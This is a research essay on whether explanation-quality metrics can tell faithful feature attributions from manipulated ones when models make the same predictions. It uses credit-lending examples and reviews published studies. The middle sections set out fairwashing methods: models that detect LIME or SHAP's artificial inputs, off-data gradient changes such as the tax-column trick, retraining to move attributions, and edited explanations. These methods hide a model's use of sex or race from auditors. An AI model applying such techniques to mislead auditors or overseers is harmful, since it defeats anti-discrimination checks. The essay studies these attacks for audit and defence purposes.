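# Can explanation-quality metrics tell correct explanations from manipulated ones when models make the same predictions?

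## What does it mean for a metric to tell a correct explanation from a manipulated one?

Researchers in explainable AI try to show why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Many models, especially neural networks, are too complicated to read directly. For tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a feature, a popular form of explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each feature a signed number for its contribution to one prediction. The methods that produce attributions, called explainers, often contradict one another, so researchers have proposed quality metrics, functions that score an explanation by how well it describes the model.

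Scoring explanations is hardest when someone benefits from a false one. A lender whose model rejects applicants because of their sex can alter the model so that an explainer reports income as the deciding feature, without changing the decision on any real applicant. The explainer then produces a manipulated explanation, and using one to make a discriminatory model look fair is called fairwashing. A metric tells the two explanations apart if it scores the true one, which names sex, higher than the false one, which names income.

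### Feature attributions and explainers

Suppose a bank scores each applicant's risk of default with a linear formula: 0.5 for each late payment, plus 0.04 for each percentage point of debt relative to income, minus 0.1 for each year of credit history, plus a constant. The bank refuses anyone whose score exceeds a cut-off. For one refused applicant, a natural attribution multiplies each weight by the applicant's distance from the average:

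| Feature | Applicant | Average | Weight | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Debt relative to income (%) | 45 | 35 | 0.04 | +0.4 |
| Years of credit history | 12 | 10 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The attributions add up to 1.2, which is how far this score is above the average, and the late payments account for most of that difference.

A neural network has no such weights to read off, so explainers work from its behaviour. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. LIME then fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the attribution.

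SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its players. It starts from the model's average output, fills in the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. Because these changes can depend on the order of the features, SHAP averages them over all possible orders. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output.

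Gradient methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied this method to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where a large derivative means that a small change to a pixel changes the score a lot.

These methods can disagree even about the bank's formula. If the features are independent, SHAP gives the last column of the table. The gradient gives the weights themselves, which are the same for every applicant, so it ranks credit history above debt, while SHAP reverses that order. Both are correct, because the gradient measures what a one-unit change would do and SHAP measures how this applicant differs from the average.

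The disagreement is harder to dismiss with a neural network. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) applies four explainers to a single prediction that a patient was diabetic. Family history of diabetes ranked first under the gradient. SHAP and LIME both gave glucose a large positive value, but body mass index counted against the diagnosis under SHAP and for it under LIME.

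### Scoring an explanation

Rawal and colleagues write a quality metric as a function q(x, m, e). It takes an input x, a model m and an explanation e, and it returns a number between 0 and 1, higher being better. The metric may also consult the dataset. To grade an explainer E as a whole, they average q over the ν rows of the data:

Q = (1/ν) Σ q(xᵢ, m, E(xᵢ, m))

The metric q takes the explanation e as a separate input, so the score doesn't depend on how e was produced. This lets researchers write explanations by hand, which controlled tests depend on. In these tests, researchers build a model whose deciding feature is known, write one explanation that names that feature and another that names a harmless one, and compare the scores. They usually compare averages over many cases, but a metric can score the correct explanation higher on average and still score the false one higher for some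 individual applicants.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

A correct, or faithful, explanation names the features the model relies on for the case explained. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case because it has legal consequences.

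Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people to grade faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matches a neural network would already understand the network and not need the explanation. Better performance by users is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations highlight random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the outputs with nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

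Manipulated explanations will usually be plausible, since there is little reason to plant an implausible one. Most people expect a lender to look at income, so a metric that rewards plausibility will tend to favour the fairwashed explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists robustness (small changes to the input leave the explanation much the same) and compactness (people can take it in with little effort) as properties separate from faithfulness. Rewarding these properties doesn't solve the problem either, because a lender who falsely tells every refused applicant that income decided the matter has a perfectly robust and very compact explanation.

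Measuring faithfulness is difficult because nobody observes a model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, treats every existing measure as a proxy with its own assumptions and calls faithfulness an open validation problem. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that any two of three well-known measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

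They attribute part of the trouble to ambiguity about what an explanation claims. For example, a bank might refuse an applicant with late payments and heavy debt, when either would have been enough for a refusal. "Late payments" is a good explanation if it means that they were enough for the refusal, but a bad one if it means that the refusal depended on them, because the bank would have refused this person for the debt alone. Controlled tests can avoid some of this ambiguity by using models in which a single feature determines every prediction.

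### Models that agree on every real case

Two models are prediction-matched when they give the same outputs on all, or nearly all, real data points. This is stricter than equal accuracy, because two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can still disagree on up to 20% of cases. A Rashomon set is a set of models that perform about equally well on a task. Some researchers, including Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, also require the models to make similar predictions.

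Models that agree on real data can still differ on other inputs, because real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Nobody aged 23 has thirty years of credit history, but a program can construct that row and run the model on it. Such a row is an off-data input (researchers also write "off-manifold" or "out-of-distribution"). Explainers routinely generate these inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that the usual way of computing SHAP combines some features of one data point with the remaining features of another, which is justified only if the features are independent.

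Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The original and fine-tuned networks made identical predictions on 98.5% of the data. When the researchers computed Shapley values from spliced inputs, the fine-tuned network's value for sex, averaged over the data, was zero. But when they used only realistic inputs, the two networks' explanations were similar.

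Whether that zero is false depends on what the fine-tuned network does with a real person's record. If it still uses the sex column on realistic records and ignores it only on spliced ones, sex remains the correct explanation and the zero is misleading. But census records also have a column that marks people as husbands or wives, and the network may have learned to infer sex from it. In that case the zero is accurate about the sex column, even though the network's predictions for women are much the same as before.

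### Two tests for a metric

Test A covers a pair of models that work the same way on real data and differ only on off-data inputs. Let model m refuse applicants because of their sex. Let m′ do the same for every realistic applicant but decide by income whenever the input looks artificial. For a real applicant the correct explanation names sex under both models, so the same explanation should win both times:

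- q(x, m, e_sex) > q(x, m, e_income)
- q(x, m′, e_sex) > q(x, m′, e_income)

The inequality for m′ is harder to satisfy because somebody built m′ to mislead. Rawal and colleagues ran this kind of test on several datasets, including a German credit dataset with a model altered to favour men.

Test B covers a pair of models that reach the same predictions by different means. Suppose that every minority applicant in a bank's records lives in one postal district, and that nobody else lives there. Model m₁ refuses people by ethnicity and model m₂ refuses them by district. They agree on every applicant in the records, but the correct explanation for m₁ names ethnicity and the correct explanation for m₂ names the district. A different explanation should win for each:

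- q(x, m₁, e_ethnicity) > q(x, m₁, e_district)
- q(x, m₂, e_district) > q(x, m₂, e_ethnicity)

Both tests follow from requirements that Rawal and colleagues set for metrics. They say a metric should show when models that make the same predictions work differently, and that a model's behaviour on inputs outside the data should not affect how the metric scores explanations of real cases.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the earlier work on faithfulness rests on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They describe this assumption without defending it, and Test B contradicts it. If it held, an explainer would be unfaithful for giving m₁ and m₂ different explanations, when their explanations should differ because the models reason differently. The assumption is easier to accept if "the same predictions" covers every possible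 input, because m₁ and m₂ predict differently for a majority applicant who lives in the minority district. But the bank has no such applicant, so observing this difference requires running the models on an invented applicant outside the data.

That is why passing one test does not imply passing the other. A metric that uses only a model's outputs on real applicants must return identical scores for m₁ and m₂, because those outputs are the same for both models. It therefore cannot reverse the order, as test B requires. The same restriction helps in test A, because if the metric ranks sex above income for m, it must also do so for m′.

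A metric that feeds the model artificial inputs has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It can separate m₁ from m₂, because changing a real applicant's district while keeping the ethnicity fixed changes the output of m₂ but not that of m₁. In test A, however, the same kind of input can trigger the income rule inside m′, and the manipulated explanation may then get the higher score.

Some researchers would not want test B to be passed. Frye and colleagues think that two models that behave identically on the data have the same bias, and that an attribution should reflect the information a feature carries, whichever column the model takes it from. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the right attribution depends on what it will be used for. They trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five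 years, leaving out body mass index. Shapley values that follow the correlations in the data still gave body mass index credit. Such credit is useful to a biologist who wants to find every gene related to a disease and has no interest in the particular model.

A refused borrower is in a different position, because the bank's particular model made the decision. Using data from an online lending site, Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset them one by one to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the Shapley values credited only features in the model's formula. This was close to guaranteed because the model was linear, so each of those values is exactly how much the model's output shifts when that feature is reset to the average. The experiment still illustrates that changing a feature the model never used does not itself lower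 a borrower's predicted risk.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) argues that neither way of computing Shapley values is reliable in general. Values computed from inputs unlike the data are sensitive to model behaviour that may never matter in practice. Existing methods that use only inputs resembling the data can mislead because they depend too heavily on the data's distribution.

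### The duty to give true reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a creditor that turns down an application to state the principal reasons. In its official interpretation of the regulation, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the bureau considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help. The applicant therefore receives something much like the top of a feature attribution without the numbers. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a procedure that selects the reasons with a form of Shapley value, which Shanklin and colleagues analyse in detail.

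Shanklin and colleagues note that one purpose of the rule was to deter discrimination, on the theory that creditors who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. A manipulated explanation defeats that purpose. If m′ refuses a real woman because of her sex, a notice that lists income as the reason is false, regardless of how m′ treats artificial applicants. A metric that fails test A could miss this. A notice that lists the postal district is accurate for m₂ but false for m₁, and an auditor needs a metric that passes test B to detect the difference.

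In 2025 the CFPB withdrew guidance on how the duty to give notice applies to complex algorithms, though the statute and the official interpretation stayed in force. A final rule in 2026 then removed the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately affected a protected group. The rule kept the duty to give notice and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Whether a model scored ethnicity or district therefore matters more under Regulation B than it did before, even though the two models refuse exactly the same people.

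## How can models with the same predictions receive different explanations?

Models that agree on every real case can receive different explanations because explainers also depend on how a model behaves on inputs unlike the real data. Manipulators create some of these differences deliberately, and others arise by accident during training.

### A biased rule for real cases and a harmless one for the rest

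Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models from a biased rule, a harmless rule, and a detector that guesses whether an input is real or artificial. The biased rule decides the inputs that the detector classifies as real, and the harmless rule decides the rest. Model m′ in test A has this design.

The detector can distinguish LIME's altered copies from real records fairly easily. LIME makes the copies by adding random noise to a case, and when Slack and colleagues plotted such copies next to the real records, the two groups were spread out very differently. Suppose the biased rule refuses a woman's application and someone uses LIME to explain the refusal. The detector classifies most of the altered copies as artificial, so LIME fits its linear model mostly to the harmless rule's outputs. The resulting explanation may describe the harmless rule quite accurately,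 even though the biased rule made the decision.

Slack and colleagues tried this on three datasets:

- COMPAS, which covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida
- Communities and Crime, which covers 1,994 communities in the United States
- German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan applicants

In each case the biased rule used only a protected feature, which was race in the first two datasets and sex in the third, German Credit. The harmless rule used a foil, an innocent feature that the manipulator wants to appear in the explanation. In German Credit the foil was the loan rate as a percentage of income. In the other two datasets it was an invented column unrelated to race, and in some runs the harmless rule combined two such columns.

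The table shows the share of held-out cases in which the protected feature no longer ranked first in the explanation. The last two columns show how often the finished model matched the biased rule's output on real cases.

| Dataset | LIME, one foil | SHAP, one foil | SHAP, two foils | Agreement, model built against LIME | Agreement, model built against SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
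| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | – | 100% | 80% |

In LIME's explanation for one COMPAS defendant, the coefficient on race went from −0.42 to zero and that on the foil feature went from zero to 0.42. The model's predictions on the held-out defendants stayed exactly as biased as before.

The manipulation worked less well on SHAP, especially with two foils. Slack and colleagues' explanation is that SHAP's attributions must add up to a fixed total. When no single feature is clearly the most informative, SHAP tends to spread that total over several features, and the protected feature ranks first more often.

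The last column also weakens the SHAP results. A finished model can disagree with its biased rule on a real case only if the detector misclassified that case as artificial and the harmless rule produced the output. This happened for at least a quarter of the held-out communities. For those communities the foil determined the output, so an explanation that names the foil is correct. The 100% in the SHAP column therefore overstates how often the explanation was false. Only the models built against LIME fully matched the biased rule's predictions.

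The manipulation depends on the detector separating real inputs from artificial ones. When it could not, both LIME and SHAP ranked race as the most important feature. Models built to fool LIME also failed to fool SHAP, which creates artificial inputs by combining parts of different inputs rather than by adding noise.

### Why thin data leave gradients free

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that gradients are also vulnerable to this kind of trick, even though a gradient is computed at the real case itself.

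A model's predictions on real data don't fully determine its gradient. The predictions are like altitude records that a surveyor takes only along a road. Those records determine how steeply the land rises along the road but not how it slopes to either side, so many landscapes fit them. The model's gradient includes the equivalent of these sideways slopes.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The data must lie on a smooth surface S with d dimensions, inside an input space with a much larger number of dimensions D. The original model g must also have bounded derivatives, meaning that no slope is infinitely steep. Then for any target explanation h that a manipulator chooses, there is another model g̃ such that, at every point x on S:

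- g̃(x) = g(x)
- (1/D) Σ (∂g̃/∂xᵢ − hᵢ(x))² ≤ d/D

The first line means that the two models agree on all the data. The second line bounds the average squared gap between the new model's gradient and the target. Anders and colleagues scale the gradient and the target so that no entry exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, which preserves the ranking of the features and ensures that no squared gap exceeds 1.

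The bound comes from counting directions. Steps in d of the D directions stay on the surface, where the predictions fix the slope, so the manipulator has to accept a squared gap of up to 1 in each. The other D − d directions lead off the surface, and the manipulator can set those slopes to match the target exactly, leaving no gap. The squared gaps add up to at most d, and dividing by D gives d/D. The hard part of the proof is showing that one smooth model can have all the chosen slopes at once.

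A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image has 784 inputs. If realistic images lay on a 20-dimensional surface, the bound would be 20/784, or about 0.026. Anders and colleagues also prove the result for two methods related to the gradient: gradient times input, and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score back from the network's output to its inputs.

Their lending example shows the mechanism with three features. A bank scores applicants with a weight of 0.9 on sex, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and 0.1 on income. It then adds a column for tax paid, which is always 40% of income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − tax equals zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. For a woman with an income of one unit, multiplying each weight by its feature gives:

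| Feature | Value | Original model | Altered model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | −1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Income | 1 | +0.1 | +400.1 |
| Tax paid | 0.4 | 0 | −400.0 |
| Total | | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Sex counts against her exactly as much as before, but it looks negligible next to 400. The two large numbers cancel for anyone who pays the standard tax. They would fail to cancel only for someone whose income rose while their tax stayed the same. The gradient with respect to income measures the effect of this change, even though the data contain no such person.

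This example also shows a limit of the theorem. Here d/D is 2/3, so the bound is weak, and the attack hides the protected feature by making other slopes larger rather than by removing it. Because the bound is an average over all the inputs, it can be small even when the slope for one feature is unchanged. The theorem is therefore more worrying for images with thousands of pixels than for a loan form with a dozen columns, unless some of those columns nearly duplicate one another.

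Anders and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers on three standard datasets to keep the original outputs but produce explanations shaped like the number 42. The explanations closely resembled the target, and classification accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single altered network produced manipulated explanations under three gradient-based methods.

Anders and colleagues propose fixing this by discarding the part of the gradient that points off the data surface. The remaining part is identical for any two models that agree everywhere on the surface. In the lending example, this makes the explanations of the original and altered models agree again. For image data, the method requires estimating the surface first, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one of the datasets.

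The repair helps with test A but makes test B impossible. If ethnicity and postal district are both coded as 0 or 1, the bank's records lie on the diagonal where the two are equal. A model that uses only ethnicity has a gradient of (1, 0), and a model that uses only district has a gradient of (0, 1). Projecting either gradient onto the diagonal gives (½, ½), so both models receive the same explanation, which credits ethnicity and district equally.

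### Retraining a network to move its attributions

The theorem shows that a suitable model exists but doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find it. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) further trained three large image classifiers with a penalty that pushed their attributions to be misleading. One version moved the attributions to the image borders, and another swapped the explanations for "elephant" and "fire truck".

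| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, across eight manipulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 70.4–72.1% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 73.0–75.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 71.7–73.7% |

The manipulation's success rate varied much more than the models' accuracy. In VGG19, swapping the elephant and fire-truck explanations worked on about 95% of test images when the researchers trained against LRP. In DenseNet121, the swap almost never met their threshold for success.

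Such training could change what the network relies on as well as its explanation. Heo and colleagues checked this for one altered DenseNet121 by disturbing pixels in order of importance and measuring the effect on the prediction. The original and altered networks responded almost identically when the original explanation set the order. Using the manipulated explanation's order had less effect than disturbing pixels in random order. This is good evidence that the altered network still relied on much the same pixels, but it assumes that the network responds to disturbed images as it does to real ones, which would be a bad assumption about one of Slack's models.

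In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) retrained networks on four tabular datasets with a penalty on the gradient for a sensitive feature such as sex, race or age. They also counted how many individual predictions changed, which accuracy figures don't show. In census data on income, the number of people in the training data for whom sex ranked among the top five features fell from about 3,800 to almost none under SHAP, and from about 4,000 to 29 under LIME. Four other explainers showed a similar shift.

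Across ten combinations of dataset and feature, Dimanov's manipulation lowered average test accuracy by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points and changed between 7% and 19% of test predictions. For sex in the census data, about one prediction in ten changed, far more than in Frye and colleagues' fine-tuned census network. Dimanov's pairs are similar in accuracy, but their predictions differ too often to call them prediction-matched.

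It is also less clear here that the new explanations are false. The retrained networks were more accurate than networks with the sensitive feature held constant, so they were probably still getting information from it. Dimanov and colleagues suggest how a network could use the feature and still have a gradient near zero for it. If sex is coded as 0 or 1, the network's output can be flat around each value and jump somewhere between them. No real person has a value in between, so gradients calculated for real people don't reflect the jump. But the researchers also found that retraining could greatly change a network's response to the sensitive feature. Some networks may therefore have come to depend on it less, in which case part of the drop in the feature's ranking would be accurate. Slack's models don't raise this doubt, because their biased rule has only one feature to use.

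Someone who controls the explanation software can manipulate explanations without changing the model, so the predictions stay the same. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) studied deceivers who edit a genuine explanation, for example by setting the attribution for every word related to gender to zero. Schneider and colleagues prove that an outsider can catch this omission if two inputs differ only in the hidden feature and receive different decisions, as when a man and a woman submit otherwise identical applications and only one is accepted. Real data may not contain such a pair, but the chance of finding one improves as the auditor collects more cases.

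### Different explanations without a manipulator

Ordinary training also does not determine a model's slopes in directions that lead off the data surface. Anders and colleagues describe these slopes as essentially random. If this is right, networks trained separately on the same data should often receive different attributions even when their predictions agree.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, looked for this directly. They use the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for models of similar accuracy that predict the same class for the same input on the basis of different features. Their experiments covered three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and synthetic waveforms) and two image datasets. For each configuration they trained 100 networks, changing only one source of randomness at a time:

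- the initial weights
- the order in which the network saw the training data
- dropout, which switches off random units during training

A fourth configuration varied all three together. The researchers kept the networks whose accuracy was within a tolerance of 0.1 to 3 percentage points of the best in the group. For pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input, they computed the fraction of top-ranked features that the two attributions shared. They did this with four explainers and with cut-offs from the top 5% to the top 25% of features. At the 10% cut-off, two random rankings would share about a tenth of their top features.

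The networks had similar accuracies. With all sources varying, one set of networks averaged 86.4% on spoken letters, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 93.1% on images of clothing, with a standard deviation of 0.2. On the tabular data, the networks' attributions generally shared fewer top features when the initial weights varied than when the data order or dropout pattern did. These differences were smaller on images.

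The importance of the initial weights fits the thin-data argument. In a linear model trained by gradient descent, every update is a combination of rows of the data, so it cannot move the weights in a direction in which the data do not vary. Unless something else shrinks them, the weights in those directions keep their random starting values. Something similar may happen in neural networks, though they are more complicated and Apicella and colleagues did not test this explanation.

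These networks made the same predictions on the compared cases but often disagreed on others. On one image dataset, up to half the test images received different predictions from at least two of the near-best networks. The networks belong to the same Rashomon set, but their predictions match less closely than those of the models in tests A and B.

### When the explainer is at fault

Apicella and colleagues warn against concluding that two networks work differently because their attributions differ. They treat low overlap as evidence that the networks associate a prediction with different features, which is weaker than proof of different causal mechanisms.

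One reason for caution is that an explainer can give different explanations for the same model and prediction. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same refusal of credit twice with the same trained model. In one run, the top three features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration. In the other, they were savings, the state of the applicant's checking account and credit history. The model made the same prediction with high confidence in both runs.

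Models with the same predictions can receive different explanations because SHAP values are usually estimates. To work out what a model would predict without certain features, the software fills them in from a sample of background rows, and a different sample gives a different answer. The number of feature combinations also doubles with each added feature, so the software may try only some of them. The German Credit data in this study had 16 features and therefore 65,536 combinations, of which the software tried at most 1,024.

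Hwang and colleagues compared this noise with the effect of retraining. They varied the model's random seed while keeping the explainer's settings fixed, then kept the model fixed and varied the background sample of 100 rows. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two smaller datasets (392 and 988 rows), while changing the background sample generally had the larger effect on the two larger ones (about 45,000 rows each). Comparing a single SHAP explanation from each of two models trained on one of the larger datasets could therefore easily lead someone to mistake the explainer's noise for a difference between the models. A sensible precaution is to explain one model several times first and see how much the explanations vary.

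Explanations can be consistent across repeated runs and still be wrong. Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the background data by clusters made repeated runs agree better, but the results could be far from those computed with the full training data.

Sampling noise can't explain everything Apicella and colleagues found, because a plain gradient involves no sampling. Slopes that point off the data are a more serious problem for their results. Two networks may treat realistic inputs in nearly the same way and still have unrelated random slopes in those directions, and those slopes can decide which features rank highest. In Slack's construction, an extreme version of this, LIME explains the original biased model and the altered one differently, even though both use the same rule to decide every real case.

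The opposite inference is no safer, as the identical projected gradients of the ethnicity and district models show.

### Equally accurate models with different genes

The explainer is easier to rule out when the model is simple. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Each model has one weight per gene, much like the bank's formula, and was fitted with a penalty on large weights. Bensmail divided the patients into training and test groups in 100 ways and tried 100 penalty strengths on each division. Each combination of division and penalty strength has only one best set of weights, so models fitted to the same division differ only because their penalty strengths differ.

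Average accuracy was 98.4%, and models with strong and weak penalties differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but their explanations ranked different genes at the top. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions for the strongly penalised models and in none for the weakly penalised models. For CCK, the counts were 2 and 87. The top-50 lists at the two ends of the range shared about 34 genes.

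These counts come from LIME, which has some sampling noise. But SHAP is deterministic for logistic regression, and its explanations also changed steadily with the strength of the penalty, so that change must come from the models.

Correlated genes are one possible cause. Suppose two genes always rise and fall together. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) then give identical predictions, just as ethnicity and district do in the bank's records. The penalty is the sum of the squared weights, here 4, 2 and 4, so it is lowest when the genes share the weight equally. A stronger penalty can therefore change which genes stand out while barely affecting the predictions. Bensmail found almost no sign that the two sets of genes belonged to different biological pathways, which would make sense if many of the genes reflected the same signals, though the test could not reliably detect small groups of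 related genes.

The regressions match in accuracy but may differ in some predictions. With accuracy this high, two models can disagree on at most 3.2% of cases. However, Bensmail averaged each model's explanations over 200 test patients who were hard for another model to classify, and any disagreements between the regressions are likely to be concentrated among such patients.

Researchers often deal with unstable explanations by averaging them over many models, but an averaged explanation can look stable and still fail to describe any of those models. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each averaged explanations this way and reported the top 50 genes. On average, a reported list shared 41 genes with the closest single model, and which model was closest depended mainly on the range of penalties the researcher chose to try. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the lists. In 43 of the 50 cases, the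 list mixed genes typical of strong and weak penalties more fully than any model the researcher had fitted.

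## What should a good metric do, and can one metric do all of it?

Models that make the same predictions can need different explanations, so a metric has to judge an explanation against one particular model rather than reward whatever most explainers or most models agree on. In 2025, Rawal and colleagues set out three principles for doing this, and other work suggests two more requirements. Each is reasonable on its own, but a metric that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can't always satisfy all five.

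### Five requirements

Local contextualization means the score should depend on the case. If a bank refuses one applicant for late payments and another for heavy debt, a metric shouldn't rank the same explanation highest for both.

Model relativism means that a metric's score should depend on the model. In the 2025 wording, a metric should not always favour the same explanation when the model changes. A metric can meet that standard just by responding to changes in the model's predictions. In January 2026, Rawal and colleagues reworded the principle for models in a Rashomon set. When two of these models make similar predictions through different internal mechanisms, the metric should favour correspondingly different explanations. This standard is much stricter because there may be no difference in predictions for the metric to respond to. Test B checks the 2026 version.

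Test A is based on the requirement of on-manifold evaluation, which means that a model's behaviour on inputs unlike the real data should not affect the scores of explanations for real cases. Many explainers rely on artificial inputs, and Rawal and colleagues think a metric should not share the assumptions of the explainers it is used to evaluate.

A metric should also accept true explanations while rejecting false ones. A metric that gives every explanation zero rejects all the fairwashed ones, but it rejects the true ones too. Shanklin and colleagues cite a comparison by Chan and colleagues (2022) that judged metrics by how often they scored faithful explanations above random ones. That is a useful minimum, but random explanations are a weak test because a manipulator may well pick a feature that correlates with the one the model uses.

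Finally, a metric should stay reliable when someone optimises explanations to score well on it. This kind of optimisation already happens. Shanklin and colleagues describe DeepFaith, a system that brings ten metrics into one framework for training an explainer. Rawal and colleagues show that a high score can mean little in such cases. For any metric that checks how well an attribution predicts the model's outputs on artificial neighbours of a case, one can define an explainer that picks the attribution with the best score. With squared error and Gaussian noise, that explainer is LIME, so LIME's top score on that metric would show only that the two use the same procedure.

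### Comparing an explanation with a reference

Agreement metrics compare an explanation with a reference explanation assumed to be correct. For a linear model, researchers commonly use the model's coefficients as the reference.

Suppose the refused applicant in the bank example had 8 years of credit history instead of 12. The attributions would be +1.0 for late payments, +0.4 for debt and +0.2 for credit history. The coefficients are 0.5, 0.04 and −0.1, so the reference ranks credit history above debt and gives it the opposite sign. Each metric counts a share of the top n features, and here n is 3:

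| Metric | Which features count | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Those in both top-n lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Those in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Those in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed-rank agreement | Those in both lists with the same position and sign | 1/3 |

The attribution describes this applicant correctly but scores only 1/3 on two of the metrics. An extra year of credit history lowers anyone's risk score, so the coefficient is negative, but this applicant's history is shorter than average, which raised the score. Rawal and colleagues object that a fixed reference pushes every case towards the same explanation, and they are right here. The bank could compute a separate reference for each applicant by multiplying each coefficient by the distance from the average, but that would in effect assume in advance that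 SHAP is correct and penalize gradients for measuring something different.

Rawal and colleagues also argue that agreement metrics ignore the model. Their example is a linear model with two features and coefficients (0.7, 0.3). An explanation that gives both features positive values and ranks X₁ first gets full marks on all four metrics. It still does if the coefficients are (0.99, 0.01), although X₁'s weight is now 99 times X₂'s instead of a little over twice as large. They call it absurd that the score doesn't change.

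I think this charge is too strong as a general claim about agreement metrics.

If the coefficients become (0.3, 0.7), the same explanation's feature agreement for n = 1 falls from 1 to 0. The metrics respond to the model, but only to the order and signs of its coefficients. They also pass test B for linear models. With coefficients of (1, 0) for the ethnicity model and (0, 1) for the district model, a different explanation scores highest for each model. They pass because someone has already read the correct answer from the model, which nobody can do for a neural network. Rawal and colleagues could use agreement metrics only for the logistic regressions in their benchmark.

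Any metric that uses only the top n features is similarly coarse. This includes AXE, the alternative that Rawal and colleagues propose, which tests how well an explanation's top features recover the model's predictions from real neighbouring cases. With n = 1, AXE gives the explanations (0.7, 0.3) and (0.99, 0.01) the same score because both rank X₁ first. Combining the scores for every n makes AXE sensitive to the whole ranking, but still not to the sizes of the attributions.

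AXE is more sensitive to the coefficients than the agreement metrics are. Suppose the two features are independent and normally distributed around zero, and the model says yes when its weighted sum is positive. The sign of X₁ alone then predicts about 87% of the model's decisions when the coefficients are (0.7, 0.3) and 99.7% when they are (0.99, 0.01). But these two models disagree on about 13% of cases, so they poorly illustrate models with matching predictions. The 2026 paper instead compares (0.7, 0.3) with (0.5, 0.3), and under the same assumptions those models disagree on only about 4% of cases.

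This criticism fully applies to many image benchmarks, where the reference is the region that shows the object. An explanation that highlights this region scores well whether or not the model used that region, because the metric compares the explanation only with the reference.

### What predictions on real data can settle

A metric that depends on a model only through its predictions on the dataset cannot pass test B, because it must give m₁ and m₂ the same score. This follows from Rawal and colleagues' definitions, though they do not draw the conclusion themselves.

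When two models make nearly the same predictions, a metric based on those predictions can favor a different explanation for each model only by a very small margin. Suppose the score is the share of cases in which the named feature recovers the model's prediction, and models m₁ and m₂ disagree on a fraction δ of the cases. Switching from one model to the other changes any explanation's score by at most δ, so the margin by which one explanation outscores the other for m₁ and the margin by which the other outscores it for m₂ add up to at most 2δ. Frye and colleagues' two census networks agreed on 98.5% of the data, so the combined margin could not exceed three percentage points.

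This limit applies to AXE because it learns only from the model's predictions on real rows. Rawal and colleagues write that AXE satisfies model relativism and can distinguish models in a Rashomon set "that make different predictions". That description is accurate, but the reworded principle also covers models that make the same predictions.

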